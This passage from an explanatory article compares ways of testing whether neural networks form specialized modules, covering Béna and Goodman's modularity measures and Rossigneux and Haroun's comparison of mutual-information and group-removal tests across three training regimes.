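|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,765 | 0.35 | 70% | Little or none |
| About 1,100 | 0.40 | 80% | Begins to rise substantially by the mask measure |
| About 100 | 0.49 | 98% | Begins to rise by the other two measures |

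By rule of thumb, a Q of 0.35 already indicates strong communities. The pruned MLPs of Filan and colleagues reach only about 19 to 24 per cent of the maximum when divided into twelve groups. If the same thresholds applied, we could not infer any specialization from their scores.

The thresholds may not apply more widely, though, because Béna and Goodman calculated Q from the number of connections, not from the learned weights, and tested only small networks with two halves. Their measure of specialization is also strict. A half that identifies its own digit with 95 per cent accuracy and the other with 90 per cent has a specialization of only 0.05/1.85 = 0.03. Hod and colleagues' tests are much less strict. They check whether groups are more important or coherent than random ones, so weakly separated groups can pass without being specialized in Béna and Goodman's sense.

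Masks also need a control. Béna and Goodman point out that masks can pick out well-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights, so a mask that solves a sub-task doesn't prove that training produced a module for it. They checked that masks worked substantially better on their trained networks.

The published version of the study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), also found that specialization emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had few resources. Specialization changed over time as information flowed through the network, so a recurrent network can pass a functional test at one moment and fail it at another.

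### When functional tests disagree

Functional tests can conflict, although Béna and Goodman's three measures broadly agreed. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, compared three image classifiers, each with a layer of 512 neurons divided into four groups. They trained one normally and one with Golechha and colleagues' clusterability reward. In the third, the groups competed for each image, and only the most active group passed on its signal.

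For each network, Rossigneux and Haroun measured the mutual information between an image's class and the group most active on that image. With four groups, this can be at most ln 4 = 1.39. They assigned each class to the group that was most often the most active on its images. They then removed the groups one at a time and compared the fall in accuracy on the removed group's classes with the fall on all other classes.

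| Training | Mutual information | Fall on own classes | Fall on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.036 | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Clusterability reward | 0.049 | 37.4 points | 15.5 points | 21.9 points |
| Competing groups | 0.649 | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 points |

The clusterability reward produced almost no specialization when measured by mutual information, but the most when measured by removing groups. The tests differ because mutual information depends only on which group is most active, while the damage from removal depends on how later layers use the group's activity. Lange and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what neurons respond to and how they affect the output.

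In the removal test, the ordinary network's gap was almost as large as that of the network with competing groups, even though its groups were arbitrary blocks of neurons that nothing in training had encouraged to specialize. This is probably because of how classes were assigned to groups. A class that strongly activates a block is likely to depend on that block in any network, so choosing classes by activity favours a positive gap. Anyone using this test should therefore also calculate the gap for random groups, with classes assigned by the same rule.
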